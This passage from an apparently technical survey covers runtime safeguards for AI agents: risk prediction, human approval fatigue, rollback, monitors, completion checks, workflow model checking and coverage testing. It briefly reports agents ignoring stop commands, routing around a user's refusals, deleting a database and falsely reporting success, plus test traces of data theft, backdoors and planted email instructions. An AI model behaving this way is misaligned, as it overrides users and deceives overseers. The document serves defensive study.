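Over 50 steps, a one-percentage-point increase in the miss rate adds 50 percentage points to the bound. Engineers could compensate with a stricter threshold if they knew the largest possible value of η, but testing particular attacks gives only a minimum.

A certificate also cannot cover behavior that changes after the assessment, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves. Protecting against such changes therefore requires checks that continue during deployment.

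### ProbGuard and the risk of later steps

The judges described so far assess what an agent has done or is about to do. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; earlier called Pro2Guard) estimates how likely the agent's behaviour is to lead to a violation later. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Walking out with the stove on doesn't itself break the rule, but it makes a violation more likely.

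ProbGuard builds its estimate in four steps:

1. Experts choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a *state*, and the experts mark some states as unsafe.
2. Engineers record the agent's runs and convert each one into a sequence of states.
3. The software counts how often each state follows another and turns the counts into probabilities. In the example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 transitions from the starting state, or about 17%. The software also gives a small probability to possible transitions that never occurred in the records.
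4. While the agent runs, the software calculates the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ.

The result of the third step is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that when the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, it turns the stove off 80% of the time and walks out 20% of the time. Once outside, it returns in time 70% of the time and stays away too long 30% of the time. (These figures are invented.) If K is the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and A is the probability from outside, then

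K = 0.8 + 0.2 × A and A = 0.7 × K.

The solution is K ≈ 0.93 and A ≈ 0.65. With θ = 0.7, ProbGuard does nothing while the robot is in the kitchen but intervenes as soon as the robot leaves. With θ = 0.95, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on.

An intervention can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. A warning leaves the choice of action to the model, so it makes a violation less likely but does not block it. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested both interventions on simulated household tasks with a GPT-4o-mini agent.

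| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent at θ = 0.9 led to fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than stopping it at θ = 0.5. Stopping it at θ = 0.9 nearly eliminated unsafe outcomes, but the agent finished only about one task in ten.

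The same trade-off appeared when ProbGuard monitored a driving simulator that does not use a language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3, its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, and it raised no false alarms on safe drives. At θ = 0.7, one warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but it raised a false alarm on every safe drive.

Wang, Wei and colleagues prove an error bound for the estimate. With enough recorded runs,

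P(|estimated probability − true probability| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − γ,

where ε is the tolerated error and γ is the chance that the error is larger. For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. Driving scenarios need between 185 and 1,016 for a weaker version of the guarantee. The experiments used only 30 runs per task or scenario, so the bound does not apply to their results.

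The bound assumes that the chosen states contain everything relevant to the agent's future behaviour. If a payment assistant's states did not record whether it had read an outsider's email, the chain would give the same risk before and after the assistant read one containing planted instructions. More recorded runs would not correct this error. The bound covers only the prediction's accuracy, so it does not limit how often violations occur after ProbGuard intervenes.

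### How well people judge an agent's requests

Designers often leave difficult decisions to a person, who may have information that the software lacks. But people who approve many actions stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone does not show carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

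To measure the miss rate directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

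The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain by low stakes alone, because the stakes stayed the same. The decline also makes a person's miss rate hard to estimate, since a rate measured on the first ten prompts would not apply to the hundredth.

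People did better in a smaller experiment with fewer decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how people respond when an agent tries to do more than its task requires. Participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 that overreached (40.3%).

In the initial sample of 94 participants, those who wrote their own permission policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed actions as they came up. They also approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their policies referred back to them, though these actions were not randomly selected.

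Fatigue also leads people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents' use of files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

In 31 cases the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Neither an attentive person nor a model can tell from the command alone what the script will do. A prompt that showed which files the script would change, and whether the user could restore them, would give either of them more information.

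Asking users for fewer, broader approvals may also help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for approval of a whole plan, as the coding agent Devin does. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is unsafe, but the difference suggests that they read plans more closely. Approving a plan still leaves some details unchecked, such as the amount when a user approves "pay the latest invoice."

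A refusal does not necessarily stop the agent either. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one person described refusing several of an agent's requests. The agent continued with a different approach, and the person could not tell whether it still stayed within the limit they had tried to set.

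## What can still be done after an action?

After an action runs, software or people can still detect that it was wrong, undo its effects, stop the agent from doing more, or refuse to accept the task as finished. These measures achieve less the further the effects have spread. For example, software can restore a file in the agent's own workspace, but it cannot take back information from someone who has read it in an email.

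### Rollback, step by step

*Rollback* returns a system to an earlier saved state. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a simple version for agents that run shell commands. Suppose such an agent wants to install a software package:

1. The sandbox sorts the command. It runs read-only commands immediately and blocks commands on a list of destructive ones. An installation belongs to neither group, so it goes on to the next step.
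2. The sandbox takes a *snapshot*, here a full copy of the project folder.
3. It runs the command.
4. It checks the exit code, a number with which a program reports success or failure.
5. If the command succeeded, the sandbox commits the change and discards the snapshot. If the command failed, the sandbox restores the snapshot and informs the agent.

In Yan's tests, the sandbox restored the folder after all 20 failed commands, kept the changes from all 20 successful ones and blocked all 20 destructive ones. The test suite had only ten scenarios, so these results mainly show that the software works as designed. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. (Yan puts the overhead at 14.5%, but these times imply about 39%.)

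The check in step 4 is the weak point because a command can delete the wrong folder and still report success. The sandbox then commits the deletion and discards the only copy. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which a run commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves everything that must stay true, though someone still has to write those conditions.

Copying a whole folder before every action is slow, and it doesn't save the memory of running programs. If a sandbox restores only the files, a running program may rely on contents that no longer exist. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) restores files and memory together and saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. It freezes the current layer of file changes, puts an empty layer on top for new ones, and keeps a paused copy of the agent's process.

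DeltaBox saves a snapshot in 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent is already waiting for the model. A rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if DeltaBox has dropped the paused copy of the process and has to rebuild it from a saved image. On the same coding tasks, two other sandboxes took roughly a second to save a snapshot and half a second to restore one. At DeltaBox's speed, a harness can save a snapshot before almost every action.

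### What a snapshot leaves out

Rollback gives a deterministic guarantee about the state inside the snapshot, provided the snapshot is complete and the restore runs correctly. Developers therefore need to know exactly what the snapshot contains. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that a checkpoint made with Git covers only the files under version control. It misses installed packages, database contents and running services. DeltaBox covers more, but it doesn't restore files outside the folder it manages or undo changes on other computers.

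Data that an agent has already read is a partial exception. DeltaBox can return the agent's process to a point before it read a secret, but it cannot recall a copy that has left the sandbox, for example in a request to a model on another company's servers.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
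- The agent or its user can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Deleting a message from a public channel fails the third condition, because people may have read it. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 tool servers by how well their effects can be undone, and put 115 (21%) in the irreversible class. The labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 changed to a class for effects that are harder to undo, so the true share may be higher.

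Restoring a snapshot can also destroy good work. In one experiment, a second writer changed a file after the agent had edited it. Restoring the old file removed both edits. Merging the versions instead kept the second writer's edit when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

The payment assistant has a similar problem with its own records. Suppose it has paid Dana $450 and the harness then rolls back to a snapshot from that morning. If the snapshot includes the gate's running totals, Dana's total returns to zero although the money has left the account, and the gate will allow another $500. If it includes the revocation bit, a rollback could restore access the user has withdrawn. Both records have to stay outside the snapshot. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, lists duplicated actions and revived permissions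 among the failures that occur when an agent repeats its steps after a restart. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers describe any rollback mechanism.

### Compensating for an effect or holding it back

When software cannot restore the earlier state, it can sometimes run a *compensating action*, such as cancelling a booking or refunding a charge. Database researchers described this approach in 1987 under the name *saga*. As *POLAR* (2026) explains, SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of an agent's plan and runs these actions in reverse order if the plan fails. This often restores the original state only roughly. For example, a cancelled hotel room may still incur a fee.

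Alternatively, a system can hold the effect back until the end of the task, as Cordon does. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether software can reverse them and whether it can defer them. It runs reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It holds back emails and bank transfers, tells the agent they are queued, and releases them only when the task commits.

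One study compared several methods on a task that includes sending an email but later fails, for example because a tool breaks or the data turns out to be out of date. No email should go out in these cases.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix, holding the email until commit | 0 |
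| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

In a second set of trials, all the main methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Restoring a checkpoint sometimes made matters worse because the agent sent its email again on the second attempt. Two older techniques also sent no wrong emails once the researchers set them up to hold messages back, so the delay matters more than the particular system. The last row shows how much the results depend on a developer classifying each tool correctly.

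In 45 risky workflows, Cordon intercepted every violation before it took effect, while methods based on existing defences intercepted 14. Chen and colleagues measured a median time of 4.17 milliseconds for Cordon to roll back local changes.

Atomix releases the effects it has held back one after the other, so some can succeed while others fail. If a task ends with a payment and an email, the bank may accept the payment and the mail server may then reject the email. Atomix retries and, if that fails, records which effects went out. Only cooperation from the bank and the mail server could rule out this outcome.

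### Detecting a violation in time

Someone or something must notice a problem before it can be corrected. A *monitor* reads the trace as it grows and raises an alert, while an *audit* examines the trace later. Researchers have usually scored monitors on whether they classify a whole trace correctly, so an alert at the first forbidden step scores the same as one raised after the damage is complete.

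Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, published in January, introduced separate measures of timing. Let *r* be the step at which an agent first breaks its rules and *d* the step at which the monitor first raises an alert. The *early intervention rate* is the share of detected violations for which

*r* ≤ *d* ≤ *r* + 3.

The *intervention gap* is the average of *d* − *r* over all detected violations, where *d* is the step of the alert and *r* is the step at which the agent first breaks a rule. If *r* is 10, an alert at step 12 counts as early, with a gap of 2, and an alert at step 18 counts as late, with a gap of 8. An alert at step 5 has a gap of −5 and earns no credit, because the agent had not yet broken a rule.

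The main test used 216 traces of coding agents kept out of the development data. Half contained a violation, such as stealing data or installing a backdoor, and the other half completed the same kinds of task properly. Each monitor judged the steps in order, each before it ran, so an alert at step *r*, where the first violation occurred, could still prevent it. Any later alert came after at least one harmful action.

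| Monitor | Violating traces flagged | Clean traces flagged | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard: 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| ConstraintGuard: 23 categories of rules | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 |
| HybridGuard: patterns, then a model if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |
| LLMJudge: GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |

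StaticGuard and LLMJudge flagged similar shares of the violating traces, but most of StaticGuard's alerts came before anything had gone wrong. Flagging every trace at a random step would give an early intervention rate of 0.24, about the same as StaticGuard's. The rate leaves out violations that a monitor never detects, so measuring overall performance requires multiplying it by the share detected. LLMJudge caught about 85% of all violations early, and StaticGuard about 20%.

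Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors are unsuitable for real-time oversight. This conclusion is broader than the evidence supports, because StaticGuard searches for suspicious-looking text. A rule that adds up Dana's payments also uses no model, but it would raise its alert at exactly the step that exceeds the cap. The benchmark also counts only the first alert, so a monitor that raises a false alarm at step 5 gets no credit for a correct alert at step 10. GPT-4o and Claude 3 models wrote the traces, and models may recognise violations written by other models more easily than real ones.

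### The last step at which harm is preventable

StepShield counts an alert as early if it comes within three steps of the first violation, but this fixed window does not fit every kind of harm. Suppose that at step 4 an assistant reads an email with a supplier's supposed new bank details. At step 6 it commits the first violation by adding the new account without the required confirmation, and at step 8 it sends money there. An alert at step 9 would count as early, but the money would already be gone.

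*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) instead marks three steps in each unsafe trace: the first that shows a visible sign of risk, the one that breaks the policy, and the last at which intervening still prevents the harm. In the supplier example, these are steps 4, 6 and 8. A monitor that has not intervened by the last of these steps misses the violation, even if it raises an alert afterwards.

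Across five benchmarks, Gu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter monitor missed 21.7% of unsafe traces by this measure and let 74.8% of safe traces finish without interruption. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on both, missing 18.0% of unsafe traces and letting 82.5% of safe ones finish. AgentDoG missed only 8.2% of unsafe traces but interrupted more than half of the safe ones.

This measure counts any intervention before the deadline as successful, even one made at the first step for no good reason, so it should be read alongside the figure for safe traces. Gu and colleagues also report how close to the deadline each monitor acted. In 1,260 unsafe traces where the agent had done something before the harmful step, their monitor first intervened at that step in 29.3% of cases and missed the harm in 10.9%.

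Requiring monitors to intervene by the last preventable step hardly changed how they compared. A combined score with this requirement had a correlation of 0.982 with one that only required detection at any point. On these benchmarks, monitors that detected a violation usually did so in time. StepShield found that timing had a much larger effect because it gives no credit for alerts that come too soon.

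### Stopping the agent

An alert prevents further harm only if something stops the agent. The harness can end the session, and a bank or mail provider can revoke the credentials the agent uses. Revocation works even if the harness is faulty or the agent ignores instructions, as OpenClaw did when Summer Yue typed commands to stop. Revocation cannot undo a request the provider has already carried out.

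Credentials that expire automatically reduce the need to notice a problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent a time-limited permission for each part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends. Under this system, the payment assistant could pay the repair bill but would lose access to the transfer tool before it started answering email.

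Ending a session does not remove what the agent left behind. One of StepShield's categories covers agents that create scheduled jobs or add login keys, which keep working after the agent's process ends. Stopping an agent mid-task can also leave the work half done, for example with an invoice paid but not recorded in the accounts. Someone therefore has to inspect the state after a stop and decide whether to finish the task or roll it back.

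### Requiring evidence before a task counts as finished

Agents sometimes report success when they have failed. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes *evidence-gated completion*, in which the harness accepts a task as finished only if the trace contains specific evidence that software can check.

Evidence about an agent's action can be hard or soft. A fixed procedure can verify *hard evidence* against something outside the agent, for example by running a test suite again or looking up a court case that a legal brief cites. *Soft evidence* depends on trusting text that the model wrote, such as "all tests pass" or an explanation of why a payment was correct.

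For a software fix, the harness might require four records: the change to the code, the command that ran the tests, the test results and the identifier of the saved version. To make later tampering visible, it links the records with *hashes*. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. The hash of record *i* also covers the hash before it:

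hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

If someone alters the test results in a record, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes that follow it. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the latest one needs to be stored where the agent cannot change it. The hash chain also cannot show that a record was true when the harness first wrote it.

Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems and found a gate of this kind documented for only two. These are GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which relies on the developer's automated tests, and OSWorld, which is a benchmark rather than a product. Most of the systems already collect suitable evidence, since 11 record tool output and nine record file changes, but they leave the user to check it.

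Hard evidence can mislead if the check that produced it is incomplete. Ng and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in which 7.8% of apparently correct fixes failed when researchers ran the developers' full set of tests. They also concede that a gate based on such evidence acts too late to prevent destructive actions. It could have rejected a false report from the Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database, but preventing the deletion would have required a permission check, a sandbox or human approval beforehand.

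### Whether correction counts as safety

This concession supports a broader objection, that correcting an action afterwards is incident response and not safety. Felicia and colleagues similarly argue that a monitor defeats its purpose if it can flag a destructive action only after seeing the result. The payment cap also supports this objection, since a payment over the cap remains a violation even if Dana returns the excess.

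Correcting an action afterwards is sufficient where the action is reversible. A coding agent that ruins a private copy of a project harms nobody if the harness discards the copy. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* treats reversibility as one of three factors that determine how much monitoring an agent needs, along with the stakes and the agent's capabilities. It classes actions in a sandbox as reversible, and payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible.

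Before an effect commits, rollback prevents harm as surely as a gate does, provided the check catches the problem. After the effect commits, only compensation is left, and people may be harmed before it arrives. For example, a full refund does not undo the harm to a tenant who could not pay rent while waiting for it.

The reply also covers fewer actions than it may seem to. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary runs from two benchmarks of assistants that handle tasks such as email, payments and bookings. A gate that took reversibility into account would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Saving files before the agent added to them would have removed only one of those requests.

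Suppose the payment assistant pays Dana $200 twice for the same repair. The gate allows both payments because $400 is under the cap. Afterwards, a monitor can find the duplicate by comparing the bank's record with the invoice, and revoking the assistant's access prevents a third payment. A completion check would keep the task open because the bank shows two payments for one invoice, but getting the extra $200 back depends on Dana.

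Even less can be corrected once the email is sent. A monitor may detect the violation within seconds, and the user can ask Luis to delete the message, but Luis may already have read it. If the harness had held the email until the end of the task, the monitor's alert would have come before the email was sent, and deleting the draft would have kept the tenant's surgery private.

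## What can be established before deployment?

Before anyone uses an agent, its developers can prove that its software has certain properties, test how it behaves, and train its model to behave better. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, so it can support a deterministic guarantee. Tests usually provide coverage-based assurance, and under some conditions they provide a statistical guarantee. Training makes violations less likely but does not rule out any particular action.

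### Searching every path through a workflow

Some developers restrict an agent to a *workflow graph*, in which each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a request for approval, and arrows show which steps can follow which. Software can search the graph for forbidden paths without running the agent. This is a simple form of *model checking*, the exhaustive search of a system's possible states for one that breaks a rule.

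*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the graph from agents written in any of four common frameworks and checks it for faults such as a step with no way out, a loop that never ends or a missing human approval.

Suppose the payment assistant has a fixed workflow with seven steps, and the user wants to approve every payment:

- `start` leads to `classify`, where the model sorts the request.
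- For a bill, `classify` leads to `ask_user`, then `transfer`, then `end`.
- For a message, `classify` leads to `draft`, then `send_email`, then `end`.
- A developer has added a shortcut for recurring bills, from `classify` straight to `transfer`.

To check the approvals, Agentproof deletes `ask_user` from the graph and searches from `start`. The search still reaches `transfer`, so Agentproof reports `start`, `classify`, `transfer` as a path that avoids approval. Once the developer removes the shortcut, the search reaches only `classify`, `draft`, `send_email` and `end`, and the check passes.

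The check would also pass if the graph had an arrow from `transfer` back to itself, for paying several bills in a row. Every path to the first payment includes an approval, but later payments would go out without their own approval. To catch this, the search has to track whether a payment has been made since the last approval. Agentproof does this with an *automaton*, a small machine with a fixed number of states. The three states here are "ready", "approval needed" and "violated". A payment changes "ready" to "approval needed", an approval changes it back, and a payment while approval is needed leads to "violated".

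The search now runs over at most 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state. It finds the path `start`, `classify`, `ask_user`, `transfer`, `transfer`, which ends in "violated".

Because the search covers every path, it can find faults that tests miss. Xavier and colleagues generated ten random traces for each of 18 workflows, and the search found a missing email-draft review that the traces had not exposed. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a 5,000-step graph. The researchers wrote the 18 workflows themselves and built in typical faults, so the results do not show how common such faults are in practice.

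The guarantee holds whatever the model writes, even if an attacker has planted instructions in an email, because the framework follows only the arrows in the graph. However, the extracted graph must match the real workflow. In LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, Agentproof recognises approval steps by the word "human" in their names, so a step called `human_review` that never contacts anyone could pass the check. The guarantee also no longer holds if the workflow changes during a run, unless someone checks the new graph.

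The search can check every case because the graph is finite and fixed in advance. An agent that chooses its own next step has a graph in which any tool call can follow any other, so the search finds a path for almost any forbidden order of calls. Even in a fixed workflow, Agentproof treats every branch as possible, so it may report paths that conditions in the code would prevent. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

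A workflow graph also leaves out amounts. The search could show that every path to `transfer` passes through the gate that checks the payment cap, but not that the gate adds up the payments correctly. Showing that would require a proof about the gate's code.

### Proving the gate's code

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system that writes and proves such code before the agent runs:

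1. A language model turns a written rule into a Python function and a set of formal conditions that the function must meet.
2. The system lists ambiguities in the rule, such as whether a refund counts towards the cap, and asks the user to resolve them. If no user is available, a model chooses the most plausible reading.
3. A model writes tests and revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
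4. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise the code or the conditions.

The conditions form a contract, {P} code {Q}, which means that if P is true before the code runs, Q is true afterwards. For the payment cap, P could be

0 ≤ *spent* ≤ *cap* and *v* > 0,

where *v* is the proposed payment, and Q could be *spent* ≤ *cap*. The function allows the payment and adds *v* to *spent* if *spent* + *v* ≤ *cap*. Otherwise it blocks the payment and leaves *spent* unchanged.

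The proof has two cases. If the function allows the payment, it has checked that the new total, *spent* + *v*, is within the cap. If it blocks the payment, the total stays the same, and by P it was already within the cap. Q therefore holds in both cases, for all values. Each day starts with a total of zero, so the total remains within the cap after any number of payments.

Suppose a programmer mistakenly compares only *v* with the cap. The proof fails. In one counterexample, $450 has already been spent, the cap is $500, and the function still allows a payment of $100.

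The condition *v* > 0 is also needed, because otherwise a "payment" of −$100 would satisfy Q but lower the recorded total, allowing an extra $100 in payments later. In VeriGuard, a language model writes the conditions. Translating rules into logic is error-prone, so Miculicich and colleagues say users need to check the conditions by hand.

VeriGuard can also fail when the agent runs, because it uses a language model to extract the function's inputs from the agent's text. If that model reads a payment of $1,000 as $100, the proved function gives the correct answer for a $100 payment. The payment assistant can avoid this because its harness can take the amount directly from the tool call.

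Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard with four models on a benchmark of prompt injections and related attacks. The attacks succeeded 50% to 64% of the time on average without a defence, depending on the model, and never succeeded with VeriGuard. A language model that judged each action directly also stopped every attack, but agents completed 40% to 68% of their tasks with that judge, compared with 57% to 85% with VeriGuard.

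It is unclear how much the proof contributed to these results. In a test that added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack rate reached zero before the proof was added. Task completion depended heavily on how VeriGuard responded to a violation. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 38% of tasks when it blocked the whole action, and 63% when it blocked only the offending tool call and asked the agent to make a new plan.

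On another benchmark, where certain users may not do some activities on the web, VeriGuard with GPT-4o still missed 1% of forbidden actions. Such misses can occur despite a valid proof if the conditions or the extracted inputs are wrong.

### Measuring what the tests exercised

No comparable proof exists for the choices a model makes, so developers have to test them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. Several groups proposed ways to measure this in 2026.

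Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, consider systems in which several agents share the work. The developers declare which tools each agent may use, which tools it may not use, and which agents it can hand a task to. Each of the four criteria is a share of the declared items:

coverage = items exercised by at least one test / items declared.

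Suppose the payment assistant consists of a reception agent, a mail agent and a payments agent. Only the mail agent may call `send_email`, and only the payments agent may call `transfer`. The reception agent can hand a task to either of the others, and they can hand it back. Developers run two tests, "Pay Dana $50" and "Email the accountant", and both succeed without either agent handing a task back.

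| Criterion | Items declared | Items exercised |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable agents | 3 | 3 |
| Allowed tools | 2 | 2 |
| Restricted tools | 4 | 0 |
| Handoffs between agents | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 7 |

Both tasks succeeded, but neither test gave an agent a reason to use a restricted tool. A test covers a restricted tool only if it produces explicit evidence, such as a refusal or a blocked attempt, because an agent that never calls the tool may have had no reason to.

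Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the criteria to ten workflows. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the test requests and ran the agents, with up to five attempts for each item. The tests exercised 45 of 65 allowed tools and 31 of 41 handoffs. In one workflow, an agent answered the first three requests for Spanish itself. It handed over to the Spanish-speaking assistant only on the fourth attempt, when the request mentioned being connected to someone else. Most of the items the tests missed were several handoffs from the first agent or involved agents with overlapping roles.

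Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes five broader measures. The last column applies them to the payment assistant with invented figures.

| Dimension | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used / tools available | 2/2 = 100% |
| Decision paths | Distinct sequences of actions observed / estimated number of possible sequences | 8/12 = 67% |
| States | 1 − e^(−n/λ), with n distinct states visited and λ expected | n = λ = 50, so 63% |
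| Boundaries | Extreme argument values tested / extreme values listed | 1/4 = 25% |
| Models | Models tested / models the agent should support | 1/2 = 50% |

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five:

C = (C₁ × C₂ × C₃ × C₄ × C₅)^(1/5).

In the example, the geometric mean is about 56%, while the ordinary average would be 61%. A low score in one dimension lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary average, and a zero in any dimension makes the whole score zero.

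Two of the dimensions can be misleading. A test suite that visits the expected number of states scores only 63% for states, and no suite can reach 100%.

The number of possible paths is also an estimate, which Bhardwaj borrows from a method that ecologists use to count species. If tests have revealed d different paths, of which f₁ appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, the estimated total is

d + f₁² / (2f₂).

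With d = 8, f₁ = 4 and f₂ = 2, the estimate is 12. If another test reveals a ninth path, f₁ becomes 5 and the estimate rises to 15.25. Path coverage drops from 67% to 59%, although the developers have tested more.

### How much a benchmark leaves out

Every coverage figure depends on the list of items behind it. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, developed a way to look for unsafe situations that an existing benchmark does not cover:

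1. A language model turns each benchmark case into a rule that would prevent the unsafe behaviour. The researchers reduce these rules to a compact set that still handles all the cases.
2. A model generates new test cases for the same tools. It first works out sequences of tool calls and how each could go wrong, then writes realistic user requests that lead to them.
3. The researchers add the rules to the agent's prompt one at a time and remove each new case that becomes safe.

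The *uncovered rate* is the share of new cases that remain unsafe after the last rule:

uncovered rate = cases still unsafe / all new cases.

In one such case, a user wants an agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a forwarded message in another thread.

Chen and colleagues generated 500 cases for each of 12 environments from three benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the uncovered rate ranged from 12.8% to 78.0%. The rate also depends on the agent. In one email environment, it was 56.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% for GPT-5, which may be better at applying the rules to unfamiliar cases. A model with 91.5% accuracy classified the cases as safe or unsafe, so small differences in the rate may reflect its mistakes.

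In two environments, Chen and colleagues also calculated the uncovered rate for the first 10 cases, the first 20 and so on up to 100. It rose at first and then levelled off, at a different value in each environment. They conclude that a larger budget gradually approaches broader coverage of unsafe behaviour. But a plateau does not mean that the search is running out of failures, because the uncovered rate is a share of the cases generated. If it levels off at 50%, half of all further cases still end in unsafe behaviour that the rules do not prevent.

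### How well developers test real harnesses

Developers can test the harness more thoroughly than the model, because they can replace the model with scripted outputs and check how the code responds, but many do not. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44% of the lines in code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a tool call and decides what to do with it.

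The researchers also sampled 700 branch conditions, the points where this code chooses how to continue. A condition is fully covered if the tests exercise every outcome. Covering a check for whether the user has revoked access, for example, requires one test in which the harness sends an email and another in which it refuses. The tests fully covered about a quarter of the conditions, and no test reached half of the conditions at all.

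Conditions that control the order of steps or the division of work between agents had the lowest share fully tested, at 14 of 98 (14.29%). For policy guards, the share was 15 of 30 (50%). The two figures come from separate ways of sorting the same 700 conditions, and 30 is a small sample. Xiong and colleagues suggest that policy guards are easier to test because a test can directly set the policy's answer to "allow" or "deny". Testing the order of steps often requires recreating a long series of earlier events.

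These gaps matter even for a gate whose code has been proved correct, because the guarantee holds only if the harness calls the gate every time. An untested branch in the harness could skip that call.

Running a line of code in a test is also not enough to show that it works. Xiong and colleagues inserted small artificial faults into the agents' code and counted how many made a test fail. On average, the tests caught 34%. Kimi Code was the best-tested agent, and its tests ran 93% of its lines but caught only 71% of the faults.

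Better tools can close some of these gaps. The researchers' own test generator found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared.

### When tests support a statistical bound

An agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time, so Bhardwaj runs each scenario repeatedly. The result is a pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for the success rate is at or above a chosen threshold, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise.

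Suppose the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the lower end of the interval is about 79%, and after 100 it is about 83%, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, the lower end is just over 85%, so the agent passes.

Developers can often test an agent with fewer runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping when it is strong enough. In one of Bhardwaj's calculations, a test with a fixed number of runs needs about 109, while a sequential test, which can stop early, needs about 52 on average if the agent meets the threshold. This matters because developers have to repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes.

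The 200 runs support a statistical bound for one scenario. They account for chance in the model's output, but not for differences between users' requests. Developers who write 20 scenarios by hand and run each 200 times get 20 separate bounds, but their assurance about the full range of requests is still only coverage-based.

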